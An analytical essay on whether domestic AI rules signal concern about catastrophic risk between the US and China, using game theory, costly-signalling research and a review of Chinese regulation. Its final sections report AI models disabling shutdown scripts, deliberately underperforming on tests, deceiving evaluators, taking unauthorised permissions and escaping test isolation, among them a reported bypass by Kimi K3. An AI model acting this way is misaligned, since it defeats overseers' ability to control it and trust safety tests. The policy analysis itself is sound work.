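# Domestic AI safety rules as evidence to foreign governments of concern about catastrophic risk

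## What does each government doubt about the other?

A government's rules for its own AI companies may be evidence to foreign observers that it takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale, through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside effective human control and control is hard to regain. The most relevant rules bind frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The question of whether rules show such concern is most pressing between the United States and China, which lead the field and distrust each other's motives.

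### The Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. Both sides described the talks politely. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and added that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), agreed that AI brought risks as well as opportunities and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

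Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, four people who had attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the same newspaper that Chinese officials regard any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats who complained about chips.

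That contrast is slightly overstated. Watson's list of the Chinese delegation includes the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more plausible account, in which the foreign ministry's North America department led, the technical agencies supported it, and China treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, offers another explanation for the failure in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He calls the meeting "shambolic" because nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork and the two sides arrived with different agendas. If Hass is right, the Geneva meeting is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders believe.

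Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the talks produced no significant results but says that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says this one-sentence statement took more than a year to negotiate.

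### Belief, sacrifice and compliance

An American official could have left Geneva doubting that Chinese leaders believe the danger is real, that they would give up any advantage to reduce it, or that they would keep an agreement they had signed. A Chinese official could have had the same doubts about American leaders. Each doubt calls for different evidence, though people often treat these doubts as one.

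Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "are not as AGI-pilled as the United States is". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Sullivan meant that loss of control sounds abstract to officials whose main interest is in spreading AI through factories and services. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts Chinese claims to be uninterested in AGI and unaware of its risks. He thinks China trails the United States because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path.

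Chinese experts certainly know the arguments about catastrophic AI risk. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders and found people in both countries worried about AI systems that escape human control. However, experts' concerns don't show that their governments share them. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided", citing tests for such risks that Shanghai AI Lab has developed. These tests are better evidence than a conference speech, but they are still only indirect evidence of the leadership's views.

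The doubts also depend on which danger is at issue. Even McGuire, who expects little good faith from Beijing, accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping a terrorist from building a biological weapon with an AI model. Agreement on loss of control is much harder to find, and a government can fear AI without fearing that. In September 2026, for example, the head of China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about AI, but the threats in it ranged from political and ideological security to cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

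American concern about catastrophic risk is also open to doubt. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan called the existential questions about AI "too imponderable at the moment" and said he concentrated on security, the economy and society instead. He insisted that he took those questions seriously, but a Chinese diplomat who heard only the first remark could have formed roughly the impression that the Americans took away from Geneva.

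Whether a government would make sacrifices for safety is a separate question, because it may believe in the danger and still consider losing the competition worse. McGuire thinks fear of falling further behind drives Chinese policy. He estimates that China is eight months behind, a gap small enough for Beijing to hope to close. After meeting Xi in May 2026, President Donald Trump said in an interview that Geopolitechs transcribed that it is "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". He added that he wanted some guardrails anyway.

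Even if each government were certain that the other feared a catastrophe, it would still doubt the other's compliance with any agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press. Sullivan wants more diplomacy than Sacks does but largely agrees that verification is hard. He says outsiders can detect and count missiles by their signatures, while algorithms and the full range of what they can do are far harder to inspect.

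### What hangs on belief

A small game shows why the doubt about belief matters. Two governments each choose between caution and racing. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the government that receives it.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Value to a government that fears catastrophe | Value to an unconcerned government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 4 | 3 |
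| Race | Caution | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Caution | Race | 1 | 1 |

An unconcerned government does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1). This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the race to its advocates, then argues against it. A government that fears catastrophe prefers caution if its rival is cautious and racing if its rival races. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will.

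Suppose the fearful government puts the chance that its rival will be cautious at *p*. Caution is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. An unconcerned rival always races, so *p* cannot be higher than the chance that the rival is concerned. A government that thinks its rival is probably indifferent will therefore race, however frightened it is. A frightened rival will reason the same way, so both can end up with 2 instead of 4 because neither knew what the other feared.

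The threshold of one half depends on the invented numbers. If mutual caution were worth 10 to the fearful government instead of 4, a one-in-eight chance of a cautious rival would be enough. A more fearful government is therefore willing to trust its rival at lower odds.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse this more fully for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing is assumed to carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the size of the leader's advantage, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and, above all, how harmful each state thinks a loss of control would be. If both expect little harm, both race, especially if they are nearly level. If both expect very great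 harm, each pauses and would do so even if the other raced. In some cases between these extremes, both want a joint pause but each fears being the only one to stop. In other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Information about a rival's beliefs is therefore most useful in the middle of the range, where a state is worried enough to want a joint pause but not worried enough to stop alone. The model comes from a preprint and has only two players, and the 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. I would rely on the ordering of the regions rather than their exact boundaries.

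Sources disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that only Washington appears to be promoting the story of such a race. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which points to the Alibaba chief executive's roadmap to superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. An American official worried about *p* will count this roadmap as evidence, even though it is a company's plan and not state policy.

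Reliable inspection would make this guesswork matter less, because each government could make its caution depend on what it saw the other do. Katzke and Futerman think inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. If Sullivan and Sacks are closer to right about verification, a government has to rely much more on its judgment of what the other believes.

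### Reasons to feign concern and reasons to hide it

A government cannot simply ask whether another is concerned, because an unconcerned government can gain by lying. In the same table, if it persuades a fearful rival to be cautious and then races, it gets 4 instead of 2, and the rival gets 1. Chinese commentators suspect the Americans of feigning concern to slow a competitor down. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for part of the Soviet Union's decline.

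American behaviour gives China reason for suspicion. When the US government went to Geneva to discuss shared danger, it was also restricting China's access to chips. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds and for keeping the chip restrictions. The state-run Global Times newspaper answered that his proposals amounted to a "'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to the Associated Press. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but Beijing would have difficulty telling a sincere proposal from a cynical one, because both leave China behind.

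A government with no fear of AI might also profess concern if it could get something in return, such as looser export controls. McGuire believes that the Chinese government values safety talks as a route to American technology. Even Singer, who favours talks, rejects any "chips for safety" deal in which Washington loosens export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

A government may also be tempted to hide its concern. Admitting fear makes it look weak and invites the other side to demand concessions in return for cooperation. If it is ahead, the admission also tells its rival that now is the time to catch up. China's coldness in Geneva could therefore coexist with private worry, as could American talk of winning. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that Americans also wonder whether China's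 stated focus on applications is "a fake out" for a hidden AGI programme. The incentive to conceal a fear of catastrophe is clear enough, but none of these officials and scholars offers direct proof that either government has done so.

### Why look at rules

Speeches are poor evidence of a government's concern, because an indifferent government can give the same speech as a worried one. A single government's statements can also conflict. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that in November 2026 Trump said he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that at a summit in Shenzhen that same month, he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". His Treasury secretary announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI,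 but no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

Foreign officials can at least read a country's AI rules and watch how the companies covered by them behave. China requires providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion to carry out security assessments and file their algorithms with the authorities. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that such models could cause. California and New York have passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

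A government that imposes duties like these puts some burden on its own industry in the middle of a competition, which a speech does not do. It usually writes them for domestic firms and voters, so there is less reason to suspect that they are meant to impress foreigners. Neither point proves fear of catastrophe, since states regulate for many reasons, and a government indifferent to that risk may accept a light burden easily. But some observers already look at rules this way. The Associated Press reported that before the Trump–Xi meeting of September 2026, Yuyuantantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state media, argued that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules work equally on its own model companies.

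## When does a costly rule count as evidence?

A rule that burdens a country's own AI firms is evidence of concern only to the extent that an unconcerned government would not have imposed it. This is the idea behind costly signalling, which economists developed to explain how people prove things about themselves that others cannot see. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, an employer cannot observe how able an applicant is. Education does not make workers more productive in the model, but able people find it easier to acquire, so the employer can still treat a degree as evidence of ability.

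Game theorists call a hidden trait a type, which here is whether a government is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. A costly signal is an action that reveals a government's type because a government of another type would find it too burdensome to take.

### Threats and reassurance

Scholars of international relations have mostly applied the idea to threats. A state that promises to fight over a border town may be bluffing, and its rival knows it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make the threat believable. They can sink costs by immediately spending money they won't get back whatever happens later, for example on mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands, which means they face a penalty only if they back down, for example because voters punish broken promises.

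In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that none of them sends one and then gives way when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders do not always behave this way. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) gives one reason why. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also makes victory more likely if war comes, so it works as both kinds of signal. When a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

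When a government regulates its own AI industry, its action is closer to reassurance than to a threat. Reassurance means convincing a rival that one's aims are compatible with its security. Scholars have long disputed whether states can do this. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it, offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, while their opponents hold that a well-meaning state can always find a gesture that is costly enough to be credible but safe enough to attempt. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

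A government that fears catastrophe could have that extra willingness, because it gains more from joint caution. But it could fear losing control of AI and still plan to use AI against its rivals once it had control. Proof of its fear would therefore not settle whether it would make sacrifices or comply.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these two features can vary independently, which gives four combinations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

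| Mechanism | How the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing and registration of algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements; votes in international bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
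| Reducible costs | Now, but it can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Most real signals combine different kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. An AI regulator similarly requires an initial outlay and then salaries every year. An observer will probably trust the outlay more, since the government could stop paying the salaries.

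Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. A state that buys weapons before a crisis has already covered part of the cost of fighting, so carrying out a threat to fight would cost it less. The same reasoning applies to a promise of restraint. A government that trains inspectors and builds laboratories for testing dangerous capabilities will need both if it later joins an agreement on AI. If it never joins, it loses some of the value of that spending. The spending can therefore affect whether the government complies with an agreement, as well as whether other governments believe it will.

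CSET classifies licensing as a sunk cost, which is questionable. Its summary defines costly signals as actions for which the sender suffers a penalty if it backs down, and that describes tied hands, not sunk costs. Apart from the expense of drafting the law and setting up an office, licensing also looks more like an installment cost. A developer that needs a licence for each new model pays again with each release, and the legislature can end the payments by repealing the law.

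The larger difficulty is that the developer bears most of the cost of a rule, while the foreign observer wants to learn about the government. CSET notes that companies may see these costs differently from governments but still counts licensing as a cost to the sender. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, gives some support for counting companies' spending. In its model, companies under intense competition make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate, and this allows cooperative leaders to reveal their preferences by announcing their intentions. But those companies are acting on their own forecast, whereas a company that obeys a licensing law is spending money to avoid a penalty, so its spending reveals much less.

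Foreign officials may care more about who in the sending government stands to lose from a rule than about what it costs industry. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that policymakers look for counterparts who have risked their own political position by giving up some control over politics at home. By that standard, a law that lets courts overrule the executive on AI safety would be stronger evidence of concern than one that gives a ministry new powers over companies, even if both cost the industry the same.

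### When only a concerned government would act

Four quantities determine whether a rule separates the two types of government:

- *c* is the cost of the rule to the government.
- *m* is the value of its side benefits, such as public trust or tighter control over what companies publish.
- *s* is the gain from being believed abroad.
- *R* is the catastrophic loss that the government thinks the rule averts.

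*R* already includes the probability of the loss. If a government sees a 1 percent chance of a loss worth 1,000, and thinks the rule would halve that chance, its *R* is 5. An unconcerned government puts *R* at zero.

The unconcerned government enacts the rule if the cost is no more than *m* + *s*. The concerned government enacts it if the cost is no more than *m* + *s* + *R*. Only the concerned government acts when

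*m* + *s* < *c* ≤ *m* + *s* + *R*.

In an invented example, *m* = 2, *s* = 3 and *R* = 5. A rule that costs the government 4 doesn't show whether it is concerned, because both types would enact it. Only a concerned government would enact a rule that costs 8. Neither type would enact one that costs 12, so the absence of that rule doesn't show which type the government is.

A rule is evidence of concern about catastrophe only if its burden on the government exceeds its other benefits. Even a very burdensome rule is not evidence if it brings the government a larger domestic reward. When the burden is larger, the difference is the minimum value the government places on averting the catastrophe. For example, a government that accepts a burden of 8 for other benefits worth 5 must value averting the catastrophe at 3 or more.

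*R* can be small even when a government is very frightened, because it measures what the rule would avert, not how bad the catastrophe would be. A president who expects AI to kill millions, but also expects a foreign rival to build the dangerous system anyway, will think a rule on domestic firms averts little, and might reject one that a less frightened president would sign. Competition also raises *c*, since slowing the industry does more harm when the rival is close behind. The absence of rules in a country racing a rival is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it looks.

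The gain from being believed causes a different problem. The more persuasive foreigners find a rule, the larger *s* becomes, and the more an unconcerned government gains by imitating a concerned one. The inequality assumes that both types gain equally, as they do in the earlier game, where persuading a rival to be cautious raises either type's payoff from 2 to 4. Suppose instead that the concerned government gained 3 from being believed and the unconcerned government gained 9, because it could exploit a trusting rival. The unconcerned government would then accept costs up to 11 and the concerned one only up to 10, so no rule, however costly, could separate them. Kydd's condition addresses this problem: reassurance fails when the untrustworthy have as much reason to bear its costs as the trustworthy do.

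Whether a law is evidence of concern also depends on how much of the firms' losses the government treats as its own. Using the same numbers, suppose a licensing law costs firms 20. If the government treats a fifth of that as its own loss, *c* is 4 and the law is not evidence of concern. If it treats half that way, *c* is 10 and only a concerned government would enact the law. Governments that see their AI companies as instruments of national power probably treat a large share of the companies' losses as their own. Governments that see them as powerful and hard to control may treat very little of the losses that way, or even count the damage as a benefit.

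### From a rule to a probability

A foreign analyst will rarely know any of these quantities. What the analyst can do is estimate how probable the rule would be under each type of government. Suppose the analyst starts with a 0.30 probability that the government is concerned, and thinks that a concerned government would enact the rule with probability 0.8 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives

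(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

The analyst doesn't know whether the side benefits and the gain from being believed cover the cost, and 0.4 is the probability the analyst assigns to their doing so. The 0.8 is below 1 because some concerned governments fail to act, either because the cost is too high or because the legislature refuses. Mixed motives, such as a wish to control information as well as prevent disasters, would raise the 0.4.

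The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here, a concerned government would enact the rule with probability 0.8 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.4, so the ratio is 2. The rule therefore doubles the odds of concern from 3:7 to 6:7, however long or ambitious it is. If the unconcerned government had also enacted it with probability 0.8, the ratio would have been 1 and the analyst's probability of concern would have stayed at 0.30.

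A rise from 0.30 to 0.46 is substantial, but it may not change what a government does. At 0.46 the fearful government in the earlier game still races, because it needs better than even odds that its rival is cautious. To raise the analyst's estimate to one half, the rule would need a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, or about 2.3. A second rule with the same ratio as the first would raise the estimate to 0.63, but only if it were independent evidence. Two laws that the same coalition passed for the same reasons provide little more evidence than one.

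With these figures, inaction is stronger evidence than enacting the rule. A concerned government fails to enact the rule with probability 0.2 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.6, so an analyst who sees no rule should lower the probability that the government is concerned from 0.30 to about 0.13. This result assumes that concerned governments usually act, which would not hold if they thought domestic rules were useless in a race.

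### Rules that foreigners were not meant to notice

Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals from indices. A signal in his sense, such as a diplomatic note, has a meaning that sender and receiver both understand, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that an observer trusts because it seems hard to fake or not meant for foreigners to see.

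Domestic preparations for war are a good example. Carl Spaatz, a US Air Force chief of staff, argued that whether the Soviet Union was building civilian shelters could be one of the most significant indicators of its intentions. Soviet intelligence officers reasoned similarly during the Cuban Missile Crisis when they reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek recounts that this was among the key pieces of intelligence Nikita Khrushchev received just before he wrote his letter of 26 October 1962 proposing a peaceful settlement. Preparing hospitals did not change the military balance, but a government that was bluffing had less reason to do it.

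The separation condition explains why an unintended audience may be easier to convince. A legislature that writes a rule purely for voters at home gives no weight to *s*. With the earlier numbers, the unconcerned government would then accept a cost of up to 2, and the concerned one a cost of up to 7. A rule costing 4 now separates them, although it proved nothing when both types hoped to impress foreigners. Domestic AI rules can therefore be informative at a fairly low cost, provided that the government did ignore the foreign audience. However, the domestic benefits in *m* still count, and they may be large for a rule written for voters, in which case even an unconcerned government would accept a higher cost.

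In *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue more generally that leaders' choices at home affect their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their foreign policy does. In their model, the effect is strong if the domestic choice involves sacrifices similar to those of the foreign choice that observers want to predict, and if the leader cares enough about the domestic result for it to outweigh the temptation to posture. Their subject is resolve in a crisis, so the model applies only loosely to AI. A rule that delays a powerful new AI model, unlike one that requires firms to label AI-generated pictures, involves a sacrifice similar to what an international agreement would require.

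An index loses value once the sender knows who is watching. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, began as a Soviet domestic campaign against corrupt officials. According to *Glasnost and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Dzirkals, 1990), Western governments and commentators welcomed it as proof of peaceful intentions, which encouraged him to extend it. The Heritage Foundation's *Gorbachev's "Glasnost"* had already warned that the new Soviet leaders wanted the West to believe their society had changed and to soften its policy in return. Even if the reforms were sincere, such sceptics could be right that Soviet leaders had an incentive to impress the West. Something similar may happen with AI. The Chinese account Yuyuantantian has demanded equal enforcement of American safety rules, which gives any American official who read the demand a foreign-policy reason to enact or enforce them.

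### How people read costly signals

All of this assumes an observer who reasons carefully about what each type would do, and experiments suggest that many people do not. In 2016 Quek ran signalling games for real stakes, online and in a laboratory at MIT, designed so that in theory the costly signal would separate the types completely. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to back down with or without the costly signal. Among receivers who got a threat that cost nothing, about half backed down (51 percent online and 56 percent at MIT).

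Quek's later study tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. The description gave the threat a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

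| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Reducible costs were the only one of the four mechanisms to raise credibility at both low and high levels. For the other three, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. High sunk costs and high tying-hands costs did raise credibility, but high installment costs made no statistically significant difference compared with a free threat. Quek suggests this is because people discount future payments.

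If foreign officials react in the same way, a light AI rule will persuade none of them, and a half-hearted one might even lead them to think the government was unwilling to do more. Licensing regimes would also be less persuasive than their total cost suggests, because that cost builds up slowly. Investment in testing laboratories might be more persuasive than its modest cost suggests, because the government would recover part of the money by joining an agreement.

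These extrapolations are shaky. Participants judged a threat of war between imaginary countries, and their answers were sensitive to wording. The four costless threats were logically the same, yet their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That range is larger than the effect of a high cost in every experiment except the one on reducible costs.

In more encouraging experiments, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found in 2018 that both sinking costs and tying hands made threats more credible to people who read short scenarios, and that members of a political elite responded much as the general public did. The historical evidence for tying hands is weaker. Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which Quek cites, found little sign that leaders' fear of punishment for backing down was crucial in any of them.

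*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) is closer to the AI case because it studies reassurance. It reports two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so the costly signal drove opinions further apart. The paper attributes this to motivated scepticism, the habit of dismissing information that conflicts with one's wider outlook.

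Some divergence could arise without any such bias. If two analysts start at 0.10 and 0.50 and both apply a likelihood ratio of 2, they finish at 0.18 and 0.67, further apart than they began. But a sceptic who decides the rule is a trick applies a ratio of 1 and stays at 0.10. On this evidence, a Chinese rule is most likely to impress Americans who already think Beijing takes the danger seriously, and least likely to impress the officials whose distrust blocks an agreement.

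Observers also give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones. In the survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans saw mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If that bias carries over to AI, repealing a safety rule would hurt a government's reputation more than enacting it had helped.

Senior leaders may pay little attention to foreign rules. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with their counterparts, and on information that fitted what they already believed. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. A requirement to file algorithms with a regulator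 is neither vivid nor military, so both groups could easily miss it unless someone whose job is to read foreign regulations points it out.

Even a rule that counts as evidence would reach a foreign leader through committees. A large experiment by Kertzer and colleagues found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did and changed their minds less in response to new information. To influence a national security staff's view of a rival, an AI rule will therefore have to be much more surprising if it appears after that view has settled than if it appears before.

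## What do China's AI rules show, and how has the West read them?

The Chinese documents that discuss catastrophic AI risk most openly have the least legal force. Since 2022 Chinese regulators have imposed a series of binding rules on AI companies, mainly to control what their products show the public. Warnings about AI that deceives its testers or escapes human control appear mostly in guidance, which creates no legal duty. An official in Washington could therefore conclude from the binding rules alone that Beijing worries about dissent and little else, or from the guidance alone that it has much the same worries as American safety researchers.

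| Document | Legal force | What it covers on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Binds companies that serve the public in mainland China | Nothing specific among the main duties |
| Policy on AI agents from three government bodies (May 2026) | Government policy | "Operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–2026) | Guidance | Loss of control, self-replication, deception of evaluators, self-improvement |
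| National standard for agent safety | Mandatory once in force; still in drafting | Not settled |
| Legislation on the whole AI lifecycle (plans from November 2026) | None yet | Disclosure of safety risks and incidents |

### What binds companies now

The most important binding rule for chatbots and similar products is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who founded Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the Measures apply to companies that provide generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Companies have duties before launch, including certain security assessments and filings with regulators. After launch, they must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

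The Measures also set rules for how providers handle and annotate training data, and they let regulators inspect both the data and the algorithms. But these duties apply to companies as providers of services to the public, so a developer that built a powerful model purely for its own use would apparently have none of them, however dangerous the model was.

None of the duties Zhao describes specifically concerns mass death or loss of control. The content duties are much more explicit. According to Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, in the Financial Times in November 2026, public AI products must respect core socialist values and must not incite people to undermine national sovereignty or damage the country's image. She thinks officials review algorithms before release mainly to check that models comply with censorship.

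*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) gives a similar account of the reviews. Special teams from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, audited how often models gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and the paper takes the faster approvals as a sign that the regulator had grown confident it could control models' output.

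The CAC had wanted stricter rules. Its April 2023 draft required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have achieved. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed it directly after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. The retreat suggests that Beijing counts at least part of the burden on its companies as its own loss. A foreign observer needs to know this before treating any Chinese rule as a sacrifice by the government.

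The Measures themselves are still poor evidence of concern about catastrophe. A government that wanted censorship and had never thought about catastrophe would also have enacted them, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. They do show that regulators can make companies test their models for political answers before launch, and the same regulators could require tests of whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. According to these accounts, Beijing has not added such a test to the binding rules in three years. That counts somewhat against strong concern, though Chinese models trailed American ones for much of that time, and a worried government might have thought the test premature.

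The Measures may also miss some of the most capable Chinese models. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Zhao says releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, and the developer has little power to withdraw copies once people have them. In September 2026, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. A rule on public chatbots would do little about copies of such a model on foreign computers.

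China's other binding AI rules mostly concern information and harm to individuals. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* lists rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022, on synthetic voices and faces from early 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content from September 2025. Samm Sacks adds a recent regulation on companion chatbots that responds to the danger of users harming or killing themselves. The revised Cybersecurity Law has included provisions on AI since 1 January 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.

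### Loss of control as a problem of faulty agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with less supervision than a chatbot needs. According to The Standard, the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

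"Operational loss of control" may not mean what Western researchers mean by loss of control. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a company's customer records is out of control in an operational sense, but its owner can switch it off and restore the files. Even a government that only wanted reliable office software would want developers to prevent such errors. The same engineering would help against an agent that resisted being switched off. The policy is therefore evidence that three powerful bodies take misbehaving agents seriously, but it doesn't show how bad they think the misbehaviour could become.

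### Three versions of a framework

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has been more explicit. It has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. As The Standard recounts, TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that it could not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In version 2.0 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was a safeguard against threats to human survival.

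TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The new version presents some earlier speculation about the future as a present problem. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems and progress speeds up. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

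The listed risks are that a model may break rules to complete a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites as evidence industry reports that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, others recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, and others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems while trying to raise their test scores. TC260 notes that such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt a model and to trust the results of safety tests.

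TC260 proposes fairly practical safeguards. An appendix on agents, which OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares to personnel management, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It also recommends that a human approve high-risk operations and that the operator revoke an agent's credentials when retiring it. Zhao says TC260 also asks developers to check safety during training. But he stresses that all of this is guidance and gives no outside evaluator a legal right to examine a model during training.

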